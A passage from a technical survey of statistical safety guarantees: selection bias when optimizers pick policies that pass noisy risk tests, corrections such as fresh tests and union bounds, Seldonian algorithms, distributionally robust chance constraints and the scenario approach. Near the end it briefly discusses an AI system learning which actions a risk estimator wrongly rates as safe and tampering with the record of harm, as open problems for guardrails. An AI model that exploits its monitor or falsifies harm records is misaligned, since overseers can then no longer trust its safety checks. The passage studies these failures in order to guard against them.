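A policy whose risk r is above ε passes only when the test underestimates r, and a policy whose risk is below ε fails only when the test overestimates it. Either way, the test removes high errors and keeps low ones, so on average it underestimates the risk of the policies that pass.

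Searching for performance makes this bias worse. Extra risk usually improves performance, so the best performers among the policies that pass tend to have a high true risk, and some of them passed only by luck. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in an agent that estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the most aggressively optimized one that still looks safe.

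For example, suppose a policy has a true harm probability of 1.2%. The bound is 1%, and a developer accepts the policy if it causes at most 100 harms in 10,000 simulated runs. The policy causes 120 harms on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, and it passes about 3.4% of the time. If the developer tests 100 such policies independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

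On average, a policy that passes causes about 96 or 97 harms in its test, so it seems to meet the bound with a little to spare even though its true risk is 1.2%.

| True risk | Chance that one policy passes | Chance that at least one of 100 passes | Chance that at least one of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.2% | 3.4% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1.3% | 0.35% | 30% | 97% |
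| 1.5% | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Policies whose true risk is just above the threshold are the most likely to be wrongly accepted, because a small underestimate of that risk is enough for them to pass. An optimizer that uses all the risk it is allowed searches near the threshold, where these policies are.

A noisier test lets through much riskier policies. If the developer runs each policy 1,000 times and accepts up to 10 harms, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 100 policies with a 2% risk passes. With 10,000 runs, a policy with a 2% risk practically never passes. The standard error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r)/n) for a policy with risk *r* and *n* runs, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. More runs don't reduce errors in the simulator itself.

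An optimizer can also make many lucky selections while it builds a single policy. Suppose the owners of the thousand-scenario plant don't know that the scenarios are equally likely, and estimate each probability from 10,000 simulated years. Each scenario occurs about ten times on average, but a few occur only two or three times. If all the guards cost the same, the optimizer drops the guards for the scenarios that occurred least often, until the unguarded scenarios account for 1% of the simulated years. It can drop about 28 guards this way. The plant's estimated risk is then 1%, but its true risk is about 2.8%.

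### A fresh test, used once

The simplest correction is to test the chosen policy again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with 100 candidates, the developer would take one policy that passed and run it another 10,000 times. Its luck in the first test doesn't affect the second, so it would pass again only 3.4% of the time. The plant's plan would cause about 280 harms in another 10,000 simulated years, which would expose the error.

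*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains the problem using an example with two policies. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. If a developer tests both policies and deploys one that passes, the probability of deploying an unsafe policy can reach 2δ. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test that candidate once.

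A single test still needs a safety margin. A policy with a true risk of 1.05% causes at most 100 harms in about a third of tests. To keep the chance of accepting a policy with a risk above 1% to at most 5%, the developer has to lower the limit from 100 harms to 83. A policy then needs a true risk of about 0.72% to have a 90% chance of passing, so more than a quarter of the permitted risk goes unused and performance falls. Holding back data for the test also lowers performance, because the optimizer has less to learn from.

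### Paying for the number of candidates

A developer who wants to test many policies and deploy any that passes can make each test stricter. If each of *m* tests passes an unsafe policy with probability at most δ/*m*, then by the union bound the probability that any unsafe policy passes is at most δ, even if the tests are not independent.

For harms counted in *n* independent runs per policy, one standard version guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, all *m* policies satisfy

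true risk ≤ estimated risk + √(ln(*m*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 100 candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 5%, the added margin is 1.95 percentage points, so even a policy with no harms in its runs would fail a 1% bound. The margin is this large because the formula has to work for events of any frequency, including common ones, whose counts vary much more than those of rare events.

Exact binomial probabilities give a more useful limit. With one candidate, the developer can accept a policy with up to 83 harms in 10,000 runs. The limit falls to 68 with 100 candidates and 51 with a million. It falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but lowering it means rejecting more safe policies.

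Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, faced this problem with 2,949 policies for deciding which users of a service should get text messages. They wanted to increase the number of users who stayed with the service without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. Their basic bound uses the measured variance of the outcomes. For *m* policies and *s* outcomes that need protection, its margin is

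σ̂ · √(2L/*n*) + 3RL/*n*, where L = ln(3*ms*/(2δ)).

Here σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation and R is the range of possible values. In the example with 100 candidates, this margin would let a policy pass with up to 48 harms. That is stricter than the exact limit of 68 because the formula covers every bounded outcome, not only yes-or-no events.

With so many policies and such small effects, correcting for every candidate often left no policy that could pass. Splitting the data also worked poorly, because a policy that looked good on one part often failed on the other. Cho and colleagues instead add random noise to the results and use the noisy results to choose a shortlist. The noise limits how much any single observation can affect the shortlist, so luck in the data affects it less. They can then reuse the whole dataset to test only the shortlisted policies, with a somewhat lower permitted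 error rate. If none passes, the algorithm keeps the existing policy.

This method found an acceptable new policy up to four times as often as the alternatives and raised the average gain by up to 150%. The guarantee permitted a 10% error rate, but neither this method nor the correction for all 2,949 policies returned an unsafe policy in any simulation, so both were more cautious than required.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

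Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. It treats an unusually good estimate with suspicion and moves it towards what the decision-maker would have expected beforehand. If both the true risks and the errors follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

*w* · (estimated risk) + (1 − *w*) · μ, where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here μ is the average true risk among the candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true risks, and σ is the standard error of the test. The noisier the test, the closer the result is to μ.

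In the example, the developer can estimate μ and τ from the candidates. The 100 estimates average about 1.2% and vary by about 0.11 percentage points, which would be expected from chance alone if all the policies were equally risky. τ is therefore close to zero, and the adjustment moves every estimate nearly to 1.2%, so no policy passes.

If the assumptions about the candidates are correct, this method needs no further correction for the number of candidates. The adjusted estimate is the average true risk of all policies with the same test result, and selecting a policy by its test result doesn't change that average. But the assumptions may be wrong. If the search starts producing riskier policies than before, μ will be too low and the adjustment will pull estimates in the wrong direction.

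The adjustment can also reject safe policies. If the true risks vary as much as the test's errors do, *w* is one half. A policy with an estimated risk of 0.9%, from a group that averages 1.2%, then gets an adjusted estimate of 1.05% and fails, even if its true risk is 0.9%.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the risk of a wrong choice part of the problem that an algorithm has to solve. They call their approach Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer looks for an algorithm *a* that turns data D into a policy *a*(D), and tries to

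maximise *f*(*a*), subject to P(*g*(*a*(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

*f* measures how useful the algorithm is, and *g* measures undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable. For a safety bound, *g* could be the policy's harm probability minus ε. Then ε limits how often the policy causes harm, and δ limits how often the algorithm returns a policy that breaks this limit. A chance constraint includes only the ε limit and assumes that the user knows the probabilities.

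The error rate δ permits risk beyond ε. If ε is 1%, δ is 5%, and a wrongly accepted policy is certain to cause harm, the overall chance of harm could be as high as 5.95%.

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* builds a basic version in four steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to find the best-performing solution that should pass the safety test.
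3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on *g* for this one solution from the safety data.
4. Return the solution if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second step suffers from the optimizer's curse, so it tends to choose candidates that then fail the safety test. To counter this, the tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval when predicting the test result, a fix it describes as a hack. A poor prediction can waste a candidate, but the guarantee still holds because it depends on the separate safety data. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* puts 40% of the data in the candidate set and 60% in the safety set, and leaves the best split as an open question.

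UMass Amherst's *Plotting* measures the effect of this caution on an artificial problem. The algorithm had to predict numbers with the smallest possible squared error, but constraints required the error to stay between 1.25 and 2.0. With very little data, it returned no solution. With more data, it succeeded about 80% of the time. It broke a constraint in at most 0.5% of trials, although 10% was permitted.

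As the data grew, the error of the accepted solutions fell from the middle of the permitted range towards the limit of 1.25, because more precise tests let the algorithm move closer to it. Under a safety bound, more test data would likewise let the optimizer take more of the permitted risk.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues also tested a Seldonian algorithm that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve treatment with three to six months of data.

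### Guarantees that let developers reuse data

Setting data aside leaves less for training, so several recent methods reuse the same data and correct for the resulting bias. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety classifier to an existing AI model. The classifier labels possible actions as safe or unsafe, and a labelled test set shows how often its labels are right. The system then acts only if the estimated probability of breaking a constraint is below the user's threshold. But the test set is also used to train the classifier, so the test results overstate its accuracy.

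Their correction, *conservative testing*, checks whether the classifier's label would change if its output moved by up to a distance ξ. The upper bound on how often the classifier gives a label counts every test case where any output within ξ of the original would produce that label. The lower bound counts only the cases where all of those outputs would. Combining the two bounds gives a cautious estimate of the probability of a violation.

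Kim and colleagues prove that the true frequencies lie between these bounds if the developer chooses a large enough ξ and the inputs meet certain conditions. How large ξ must be depends on how well the test data cover the inputs and how sharply the classifier's output can change.

They also prove that the test data needed to keep both kinds of classification error below α grow at most in proportion to α^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of measurements in the input. With ten measurements, halving α multiplies this upper bound by 1,024.

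In experiments, the framework was up to 28 times safer than earlier methods at similar performance in production planning, 140 times safer in simulated robot navigation and 3 times safer in text generation. The robot's collision rate over ten million test cases was below one in 10,000 at some settings. In production planning and text generation, violations stayed below the chosen threshold. But performance can drop if the user's threshold is very different from the one used in training.

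The text experiment is weak evidence about the optimizer's curse. The system chose at random among the answers that passed, rather than picking the most helpful one, so it did little to favor answers whose risk had been underestimated. Another AI model decided which answers counted as harmless, and its mistakes would not appear in the results.

Prinster and colleagues correct the selection bias differently. They start with a policy that is safe enough and an optimized policy of unknown risk. Between the two, they construct a range of policies, each with a cap β on how much more likely any action can be than under the safe policy. The algorithm raises β in steps and estimates the risk at each level using data from the safe policy. It assumes the next, unseen case will cause the largest possible loss, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

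They prove that the chosen policy's expected loss is at most

limit + max(limit, B − limit) · *s*,

where B is the largest possible loss and *s* measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one data point changed. If B is 1, the limit is 1% and *s* is 0.01, the guarantee allows a risk of 1.99%. Very strict limits therefore need a very stable choice. The proof also assumes exact weights for the past data, which the experiments approximate, and a stable mix of situations. It limits risk only on average over possible datasets, so an unlucky dataset can still produce a riskier policy.

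In one experiment, a program designed sequences of symbols. Without the correction, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules of the task. With a moderate limit, above 60%, the program found slightly better sequences than with no limit, because it wasted fewer attempts. Safety also improved, but tightening the limit far enough would reduce performance.

The same bias appears in conformal prediction. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing the smallest of several valid prediction sets can destroy the coverage guarantee. Suppose ten methods each fail on a different tenth of the cases, and the method that fails always gives the smallest set. Each method is right 90% of the time, but the smallest set is always wrong. The paper's remedy also relies on making the selection stable, so that it depends less on chance features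 of the data.

### After a failed test

A developer whose policy fails the safety test will probably change it and try again. Even with fresh data each time, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over *k* tries can reach *k*δ, up to a maximum of 1. (The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gives 2δ, which is correct only for two tries.) If δ = 5% and the tries are independent, the chance over 20 tries is up to 64%.

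Reusing test data can also bias the estimate. Thomas and colleagues compare two versions of an algorithm that repeatedly searches for better policies. One discards its test data after accepting a new policy. The other keeps the data, even though earlier test results influenced which policies it ran and therefore what data it collected. They recommend the second version because its growing test set makes it much more efficient, and they expect the bias to be small. In their experiments on three tasks, it wrongly accepted policies less than 0.6% of the time, against a permitted 5%. That rate is per policy, and it does not guarantee the same result for an optimizer that searches harder for weaknesses in the test.

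One way to allow retries is to divide δ among them in advance, for instance by allowing an error rate of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)) on try *k*. These rates never add up to more than δ, however many tries there are. In the example with 10,000 runs, the first try could have up to 80 harms and the tenth only 68. The developer must count every try, including any it didn't submit to the regulator.

Another way is to test policies in a fixed order, from cautious to risky, and stop at the first failure. The developer can then accept an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, so the overall error rate stays at δ without dividing δ among the tests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for systems that may decline to answer. It chooses a design on one part of the data, then tests progressively lower thresholds on separate data. If no threshold passes, the system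 gives no answers for that group of cases. One unlucky result ends the search, however, even if the next policy would have been safe and performed better.

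## What if the world model is wrong?

A fresh test in a simulator can guard against a lucky result, but it cannot reveal an error built into the simulator. Suppose a policy causes harm in 1% of simulated years and 2% of real ones. Running ten million more simulated years would reduce the sampling noise, but the estimate would stay close to 1%. Statisticians call this error *misspecification*, meaning that the assumed probabilities differ from the true ones.

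Real experience can reveal the error, but only slowly when harm is rare. A plant with a true yearly risk of 2% has a 36% chance of running for fifty years without an accident.

### No margin at the threshold

In the thousand-scenario plant, the optimal plan leaves scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded, and their modelled probabilities add up to exactly 1%. If the true probability of one of them is 0.11% instead of 0.1%, and the other nine are as modelled, the plant breaks the bound. A plan with five unguarded scenarios would meet the bound even if all five were twice as likely as the model assumes. Errors about guarded scenarios don't matter, because the guards work perfectly.

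If the model were as likely to overestimate the total probability of the ten scenarios as to underestimate it, a plan at the threshold would break the bound about half the time. In practice, such a plan breaks the bound more often, because the optimizer selects for scenarios whose probability the model understates.

Suppose the model halves the probabilities of scenarios 501 to 520 and assigns the missing 1% to a year in which nothing goes wrong. Leaving scenario 501 unguarded then saves 501 units for an apparent 0.05 percentage points of risk, or 1,002 units per 0.1 point, while no correctly modelled scenario saves more than 1,000. The optimizer therefore leaves all twenty unguarded and saves 10,210 units instead of 9,955. The modelled risk is 1% and the true risk is 2%. The model is wrong about only one scenario in fifty, but every scenario the plan leaves unguarded is one of these. More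 runs of the same model would lead to the same plan.

### A bound that holds for many models

One remedy is to require that the bound hold for every distribution in an *ambiguity set*, a collection of distributions that might plausibly be the true one:

sup over P in 𝒫 of P(harm) ≤ ε.

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, and "sup" means the highest probability of harm that distributions in the set reach or approach. Geng and Xie call this an ambiguous chance constraint, and most later literature calls it *distributionally robust*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. An ordinary chance constraint is the special case in which the set contains one distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models already allow this kind of bound, because they return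 a set of distributions for each state and action.

The optimizer still uses all the permitted risk, now measured under the worst distribution in the set. The modelled risk is then below ε by a margin that depends on the set.

### Five unguarded scenarios instead of ten

The simplest margin comes from *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of scenarios with probabilities p_j and q_j, it is

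½ · Σ |p_j − q_j|.

The factor of one half is there because any probability added to one scenario must come from another.

Suppose the plant's true distribution may differ from the model by up to 0.5 percentage points in total variation. If *k* scenarios are unguarded, the model gives a risk of 0.1*k* per cent. In the worst case, 0.5 points of probability move from guarded scenarios to unguarded ones, so the constraint is

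0.1*k* + 0.5 ≤ 1.

Under the robust bound, the optimizer may leave only five scenarios unguarded. It picks the five with the most expensive guards, scenarios 996 to 1,000, which makes its worst-case risk exactly 1%. It saves 4,990 units instead of 9,955. If the model is right, accidents happen half as often as before, but each still does at least 992 units of harm. The robust bound reduces the probability of harm but doesn't change which harms the optimizer prefers.

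The owners can then dispute the permitted model error as well as the threshold. Reducing the permitted error from 0.5 to 0.4 points would let them leave scenario 995 unguarded and save 995 units a year, the same amount they would save by raising the threshold from 1% to 1.1%.

The robust constraint is no harder to compute here than the original one, because the verifier only has to replace 1% with 0.5%. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022) use the same reduction in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* for a controller that replans at every step. They prove that the robust constraint holds whenever the modelled probability of a violation plus the radius of the set is at most ε. If the radius is larger than ε, no policy can meet this condition. The plant's owners could still guard against every possible scenario, provided that their list of scenarios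 is complete.

*Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programming with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2020) describes the same kind of reduction for the φ-divergences, a family of distances that includes total variation. For strict thresholds, though, many of these distances leave no allowance. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) compared five φ-divergences on 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the reference distribution that needed the smallest radius to cover all 25, then calculated how much risk a 1% bound would still permit under that reference.

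| Distance | Permitted risk under the reference distribution |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0 |
| Hellinger | 0 |
| χ² | 0.03% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.49% |

The total variation radius was 24 percentage points, far more than the 1% threshold. The likelihood-ratio distance instead limits how many times likelier an event can be than the reference distribution implies. If the limit is M, the permitted risk is ε/M, which stays above zero however small ε is. In this example M was 2.05.

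This proportional margin has two drawbacks. First, the reference distribution needs tails at least as heavy as those of every distribution in the set, so Heinlein and colleagues had to use one with a standard deviation of 2.03, whose heavier tails already make extreme events more likely. Second, if the reference gives an event zero probability, so does every distribution in the set, because any multiple of zero is zero. The margin therefore doesn't cover an earthquake if the plant's engineers never thought of one.

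### When only the mean and variance are known

Another ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose harm occurs when some quantity C, such as the pressure in a tank, exceeds a limit ℓ. *Cantelli's inequality* states that for any λ above zero,

P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone, because one distribution reaches it exactly. That distribution puts probability σ²/(σ² + λ²) on the value μ + λ and the rest on a single value slightly below the mean.

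Setting the right-hand side to ε shows how far the mean must stay below the limit:

ℓ − μ ≥ σ · √(1/ε − 1).

For a 1% risk, the gap is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with about 2.3 if C follows a normal distribution. For a one-in-a-million risk, it is about 1,000 standard deviations instead of 4.8.

Part of this extra distance also limits how bad the worst outcomes are. For this ambiguity set, the worst-case value at risk equals the worst-case CVaR, so a policy that meets the Cantelli limit for 1% also keeps the average of its worst 1% of outcomes within ℓ. An ordinary chance constraint does not ensure this.

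The set has no radius to choose, but the mean and variance must be estimated, and any error in them carries over to the bound. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set stays large even when plentiful data could rule most of them out. Knowing the distribution's shape helps. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) describes a study of a small power grid with two wind farms, in which assuming that forecast errors cluster around a single peak consistently reduced the cost of meeting the robust constraint.

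A problem with a single constraint of this kind usually reduces to a convex one that standard software solves quickly. The problem is much harder when several conditions must hold together with one overall probability, and in general no efficient algorithm is known.

### Outcomes close to the observed ones

A *Wasserstein ball* contains all distributions within a set distance of a reference distribution. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. The ball's radius limits that work. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the ordinary chance constraint.

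Suppose a warehouse robot has made 1,000 recorded trips without touching anything, and the bound allows contact on 1% of trips. The way to reach that limit with the least movement is to shift the obstacles on the ten trips that came closest to contact. If the clearances on those trips add up to 5 metres, turning them all into contacts takes an average of 5 millimetres of movement over the 1,000 trips. The policy therefore meets the robust bound for any radius up to 5 millimetres. Unlike the likelihood-ratio set, the ball includes unobserved outcomes, as long as they are close to observed ones.

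An optimizer under this constraint has to choose which recorded cases may fail. This usually requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take very long. According to *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, general solvers sometimes still had large gaps between their best solution and the best possible one after an hour. On one planning problem with 100 scenarios, a specialised method reduced gaps of 40–80% to below 15% and solved some instances completely.

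Statistical theory can give a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. But with *d* uncertain quantities (*d* > 2), halving this radius takes 2^*d* times as much data, or about a million times when *d* is 20. In practice, researchers usually try several radii and keep one that works well on held-out data.

Both methods assume that the data come from the true distribution. Like the guarantees from sampled scenarios, they account for the limited sample size. If the data come from a faulty simulator, collecting more of them shrinks the ball around the wrong distribution. A radius that covers misspecification has to be based on other evidence, such as a comparison of the simulator with real measurements or rival models.

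### Training agents with Cantelli's inequality

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds Cantelli's inequality into reinforcement learning. Its method, Canary, maximises reward while requiring the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit ℓ to be at most ε. During training, Canary replaces this requirement with the Cantelli condition on the mean and variance of the cost.

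The replacement also makes learning more stable. With a 2% threshold, a method that counts overruns has few examples to learn from, and a CVaR estimate uses only the worst 2% of runs. Estimates of the mean and variance use every run that has any cost. Canary changes the policy in small steps because estimates from the current policy are reliable only for similar policies. If no step within reach meets the Cantelli condition, Canary takes the one that brings the policy closest to meeting it. If even the average cost is above the limit, it lowers the average first.

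Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run forward without using too much energy, another robot had to reach targets without entering hazardous areas, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles too often. The researchers allowed 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit and trained 30 policies per method on each task. The table gives averages over the second half of training for Canary, for a method that limits CVaR (CVaR-CPO) and for one with no limit.

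| Task | Overruns, Canary | Overruns, CVaR limit | Overruns, no limit | Reward, Canary | Reward, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.2% | 3.8% | 69.4% | 81 | 123 | 1,321 |
| Reaching targets | 1.1% | 1.5% | 51.2% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| Frozen lake | 1.6% | 2.0% | 30.8% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Canary kept overruns within 2% of runs in all 30 policies for the running task and in 87% of the policies for each of the other two tasks. The CVaR method did so in none of the running policies and in 87% and 53% of the policies for the other two tasks. CPO, which counts overruns directly, almost never met the 2% limit. But Canary's caution reduced its reward. In the running task, it earned 81 units, compared with 203 for CPO, which had overruns on 3.0% of runs.

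In two of the tasks, the policies were safe without meeting the Cantelli condition. For a 2% risk, the condition requires the average cost to be seven standard deviations below the limit. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations in the running task and 5.0 in the target task, and none of the 60 policies met the condition. At those median distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the actual costs were less extreme than in the worst-case distribution with the same mean and variance.

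The same results show that assuming a normal distribution, though convenient, can badly underestimate how often overruns occur. At those distances, a normal distribution would give overrun rates of around one in a billion in the running task and one in ten million in the target task. The measured rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

The experiments cover only misspecification of the cost distribution's shape. Tangri and Calliess estimated the mean and variance in the same simulators that they used to measure safety. If a real robot's motors used more power than the simulated ones, its average cost would be higher than estimated, and Cantelli's inequality would use a mean that is too low.

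### Letting evidence choose the set

Bengio and colleagues build the ambiguity set from rival theories about the world. They assume that one of these theories is right, though nobody knows which. If an action's probability of harm is below the threshold under every theory in the set, the true probability is below it too. But a large set will nearly always include a theory that predicts disaster, so the method includes only theories that the evidence supports well enough.

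Each theory starts with a *prior*, a weight that represents its plausibility before any data. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule turns this into a *posterior*, which rises for theories that predicted the data well. The method ranks theories by posterior and keeps theory *i* if

posterior of *i* ≥ α · (total posterior of *i* and all theories ranked above it).

It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

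For example, suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.8% and 30%. With α = 5%, the method drops the third theory, because 1% is less than 5% of the total. The highest remaining estimate is 0.8%, so the action passes a 1% bound. With α = 0.5%, the method keeps the third theory and blocks the action. An average weighted by the posteriors would be 0.55%, which would pass the 1% bound.

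Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the method's estimate, however long the system runs. The data need not be independent. They also give a simpler rule for independent data, which picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. This rule is eventually safe, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data it needs.

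The proof requires the true theory to have some prior weight, and the smaller that weight is, the smaller α has to be for the guarantee to hold. If the truth is one of 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ is 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so the method must keep theories with almost no support.

In their experiment, an agent made choices that could cause an explosion, and one of 1,024 equally likely theories determined which features of an option raised its payoff. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage over averaging. It also cannot show what happens under misspecification,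 since the true theory was always among the 1,024.

### If the truth lies outside the set

Every robust guarantee depends on its set of distributions containing the true one, and no proof from inside the model can establish that. If the model is a set of theories and the true theory is missing, more data may not fix the error. Independent data move the posterior towards the theories closest to the truth overall, and those may still be badly wrong about a rare accident.

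A robust bound at least fails gradually. If the true distribution is within *s* of some distribution in the set, measured in total variation, the true risk is at most ε + *s*. Suppose the plant's model gives scenarios 501 to 520 a quarter of their true probabilities, while its owners allow for an error of 0.5 percentage points. The optimizer leaves all twenty unguarded at a modelled risk of 0.5%. The true distribution is 1.5 points from the model, one point outside the set, and the true risk is 2%. The ordinary bound would have allowed a further 0.5% of modelled risk, raising the true risk to 2.5%.

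### If the set is too large

If a designer makes the set large enough to include almost anything, the system may be unable to act, as with Heinlein and colleagues' zeros and Bengio and colleagues' idle agent. More data, knowledge about shape and a better choice of distance can make the set smaller without excluding the truth. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that growing computing power will tighten such bounds by letting neural networks estimate the posterior more accurately. Better estimates would help with known theories but would not add a missing one.

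If engineers can't justify a radius below 2 percentage points, they don't know the plant well enough to certify a 1% risk for any design, unless that design would be harmless in every scenario. Choosing a smaller radius to get the system running would make the certificate easier to obtain without making the plant safer.

### If the optimizer exploits the model's errors

An optimizer looks for policies that perform well according to the model, and it may find them where the model is inaccurate. A robust bound helps because, if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, its worst case is valid for every policy at once. The optimizer can then compare a million policies without the corrections that repeated noisy tests require.

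But a set based on ordinary operation may not cover what an unusual policy does. If a robot has always driven at walking pace, its records contain little information about how it brakes at 40 kilometres an hour. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) studies sets whose radius depends on the decision, so a designer could use a larger radius for policies further from past experience. Prinster and colleagues' cap on how far a policy may depart from a safe one is another way to keep the optimizer near the data. Both reduce performance, and the first requires someone to judge how quickly the model gets worse further from the data.

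If a learned model estimates the risk, the system proposing the actions may learn which actions the estimator wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also consider a system that could tamper with the record of harm. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the first tampering, so no evidence can distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, the method would probably keep both theories. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

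## What do guarantees from sampled scenarios cover?

A designer who has no reliable model of the probabilities can sometimes work directly from samples. In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in the mid-2000s, the designer draws N samples of the uncertain quantities and finds the best design that is safe in all of them. A theorem bounds the probability that this design fails in a new sample. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a substantial part of the research on verifying systems from data relies on this method.

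Suppose an engineer must choose the height of a flood wall and has N sampled years of floods. The cheapest wall that would have held in all of them is as high as the highest flood in the sample. Let *h* be the height that floods exceed in a fraction ε of years. The wall is lower than *h* only if none of the N floods exceeds *h*, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. To limit the chance of building a wall with more than a 1% yearly risk to one in 100,000, the engineer needs 0.99^N ≤ 0.00001, which means at least 1,146 years of floods. The calculation works for any distribution of floods.

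### A few samples determine the design

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extend this to designs with *d* adjustable numbers. Their theorem requires a convex problem, in which any weighted average of two designs that are safe in a scenario is also safe in it. If V is the probability that the chosen design fails in a new scenario, then

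P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, *i*) · ε^*i* · (1 − ε)^(N − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1.

C(N, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* samples out of N. The probability on the left is over the random draw of samples, since a different set would have produced a different design. The right-hand side is the chance that fewer than *d* of the N samples fall in an event of probability ε. With *d* = 1, it reduces to the flood wall's (1 − ε)^N.

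The number *d* appears because a convex problem has at most *d* *support samples*, however many samples the designer draws. A support sample is one whose removal would change the design, like the highest flood. The other samples act as tests that the design has passed, and a high-risk design would be unlikely to pass so many.

But nobody knows in advance which samples will be the support samples, so the bound has to allow for every possibility. An earlier bound crudely multiplied the chance of passing the tests by the number of ways to choose *d* samples. Campi and Garatti compare the two bounds on the narrowest straight strip that contains 1,650 random points. The strip has three adjustable numbers: its slope, height and width. The new theorem limits the chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution to about one in 100,000. The old bound gives a limit of 48, which is useless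 because a probability can't exceed 1.

For a design with ten adjustable numbers, a 1% risk and a one-in-100,000 chance of error, the theorem requires 2,942 samples. Geng and Xie give a rougher formula that needs only a pocket calculator:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + *d*),

where β is the permitted chance of an unlucky sample. Here it gives 200 × (11.5 + 10), or about 4,300.

N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so much higher confidence takes relatively few extra samples. The flood engineer could reduce β from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion by doubling the number of years. Lowering the risk takes many more samples, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. At a risk of 0.1%, the ten-number design needs 29,513 samples, and at one in a million even the flood wall needs about 11.5 million. Designs with more adjustable numbers also need more samples. A design with a million of them, which is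 small for a neural network, would need about 100 million samples for a 1% risk even if the problem were convex.

The number of candidate designs doesn't matter. The engineer can choose among infinitely many wall heights without the corrections needed when many candidates each get a separate noisy test.

### Discarding samples to use more of the allowance

A design that is safe in every sample usually leaves much of its risk allowance unused. With *d* design variables and *N* samples, its average risk is at most *d*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.34% for the ten-number design with a 1% limit. This caution can greatly reduce profit when losses are heavy-tailed. Blanchet and colleagues show that, with an early formula for the sample size, the profit from the scenario approach shrinks to a negligible fraction of the best attainable profit as the risk limit ε approaches zero.

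Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, therefore let the optimizer discard *k* of the N samples and design only for the others. They prove that the risk is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β, if

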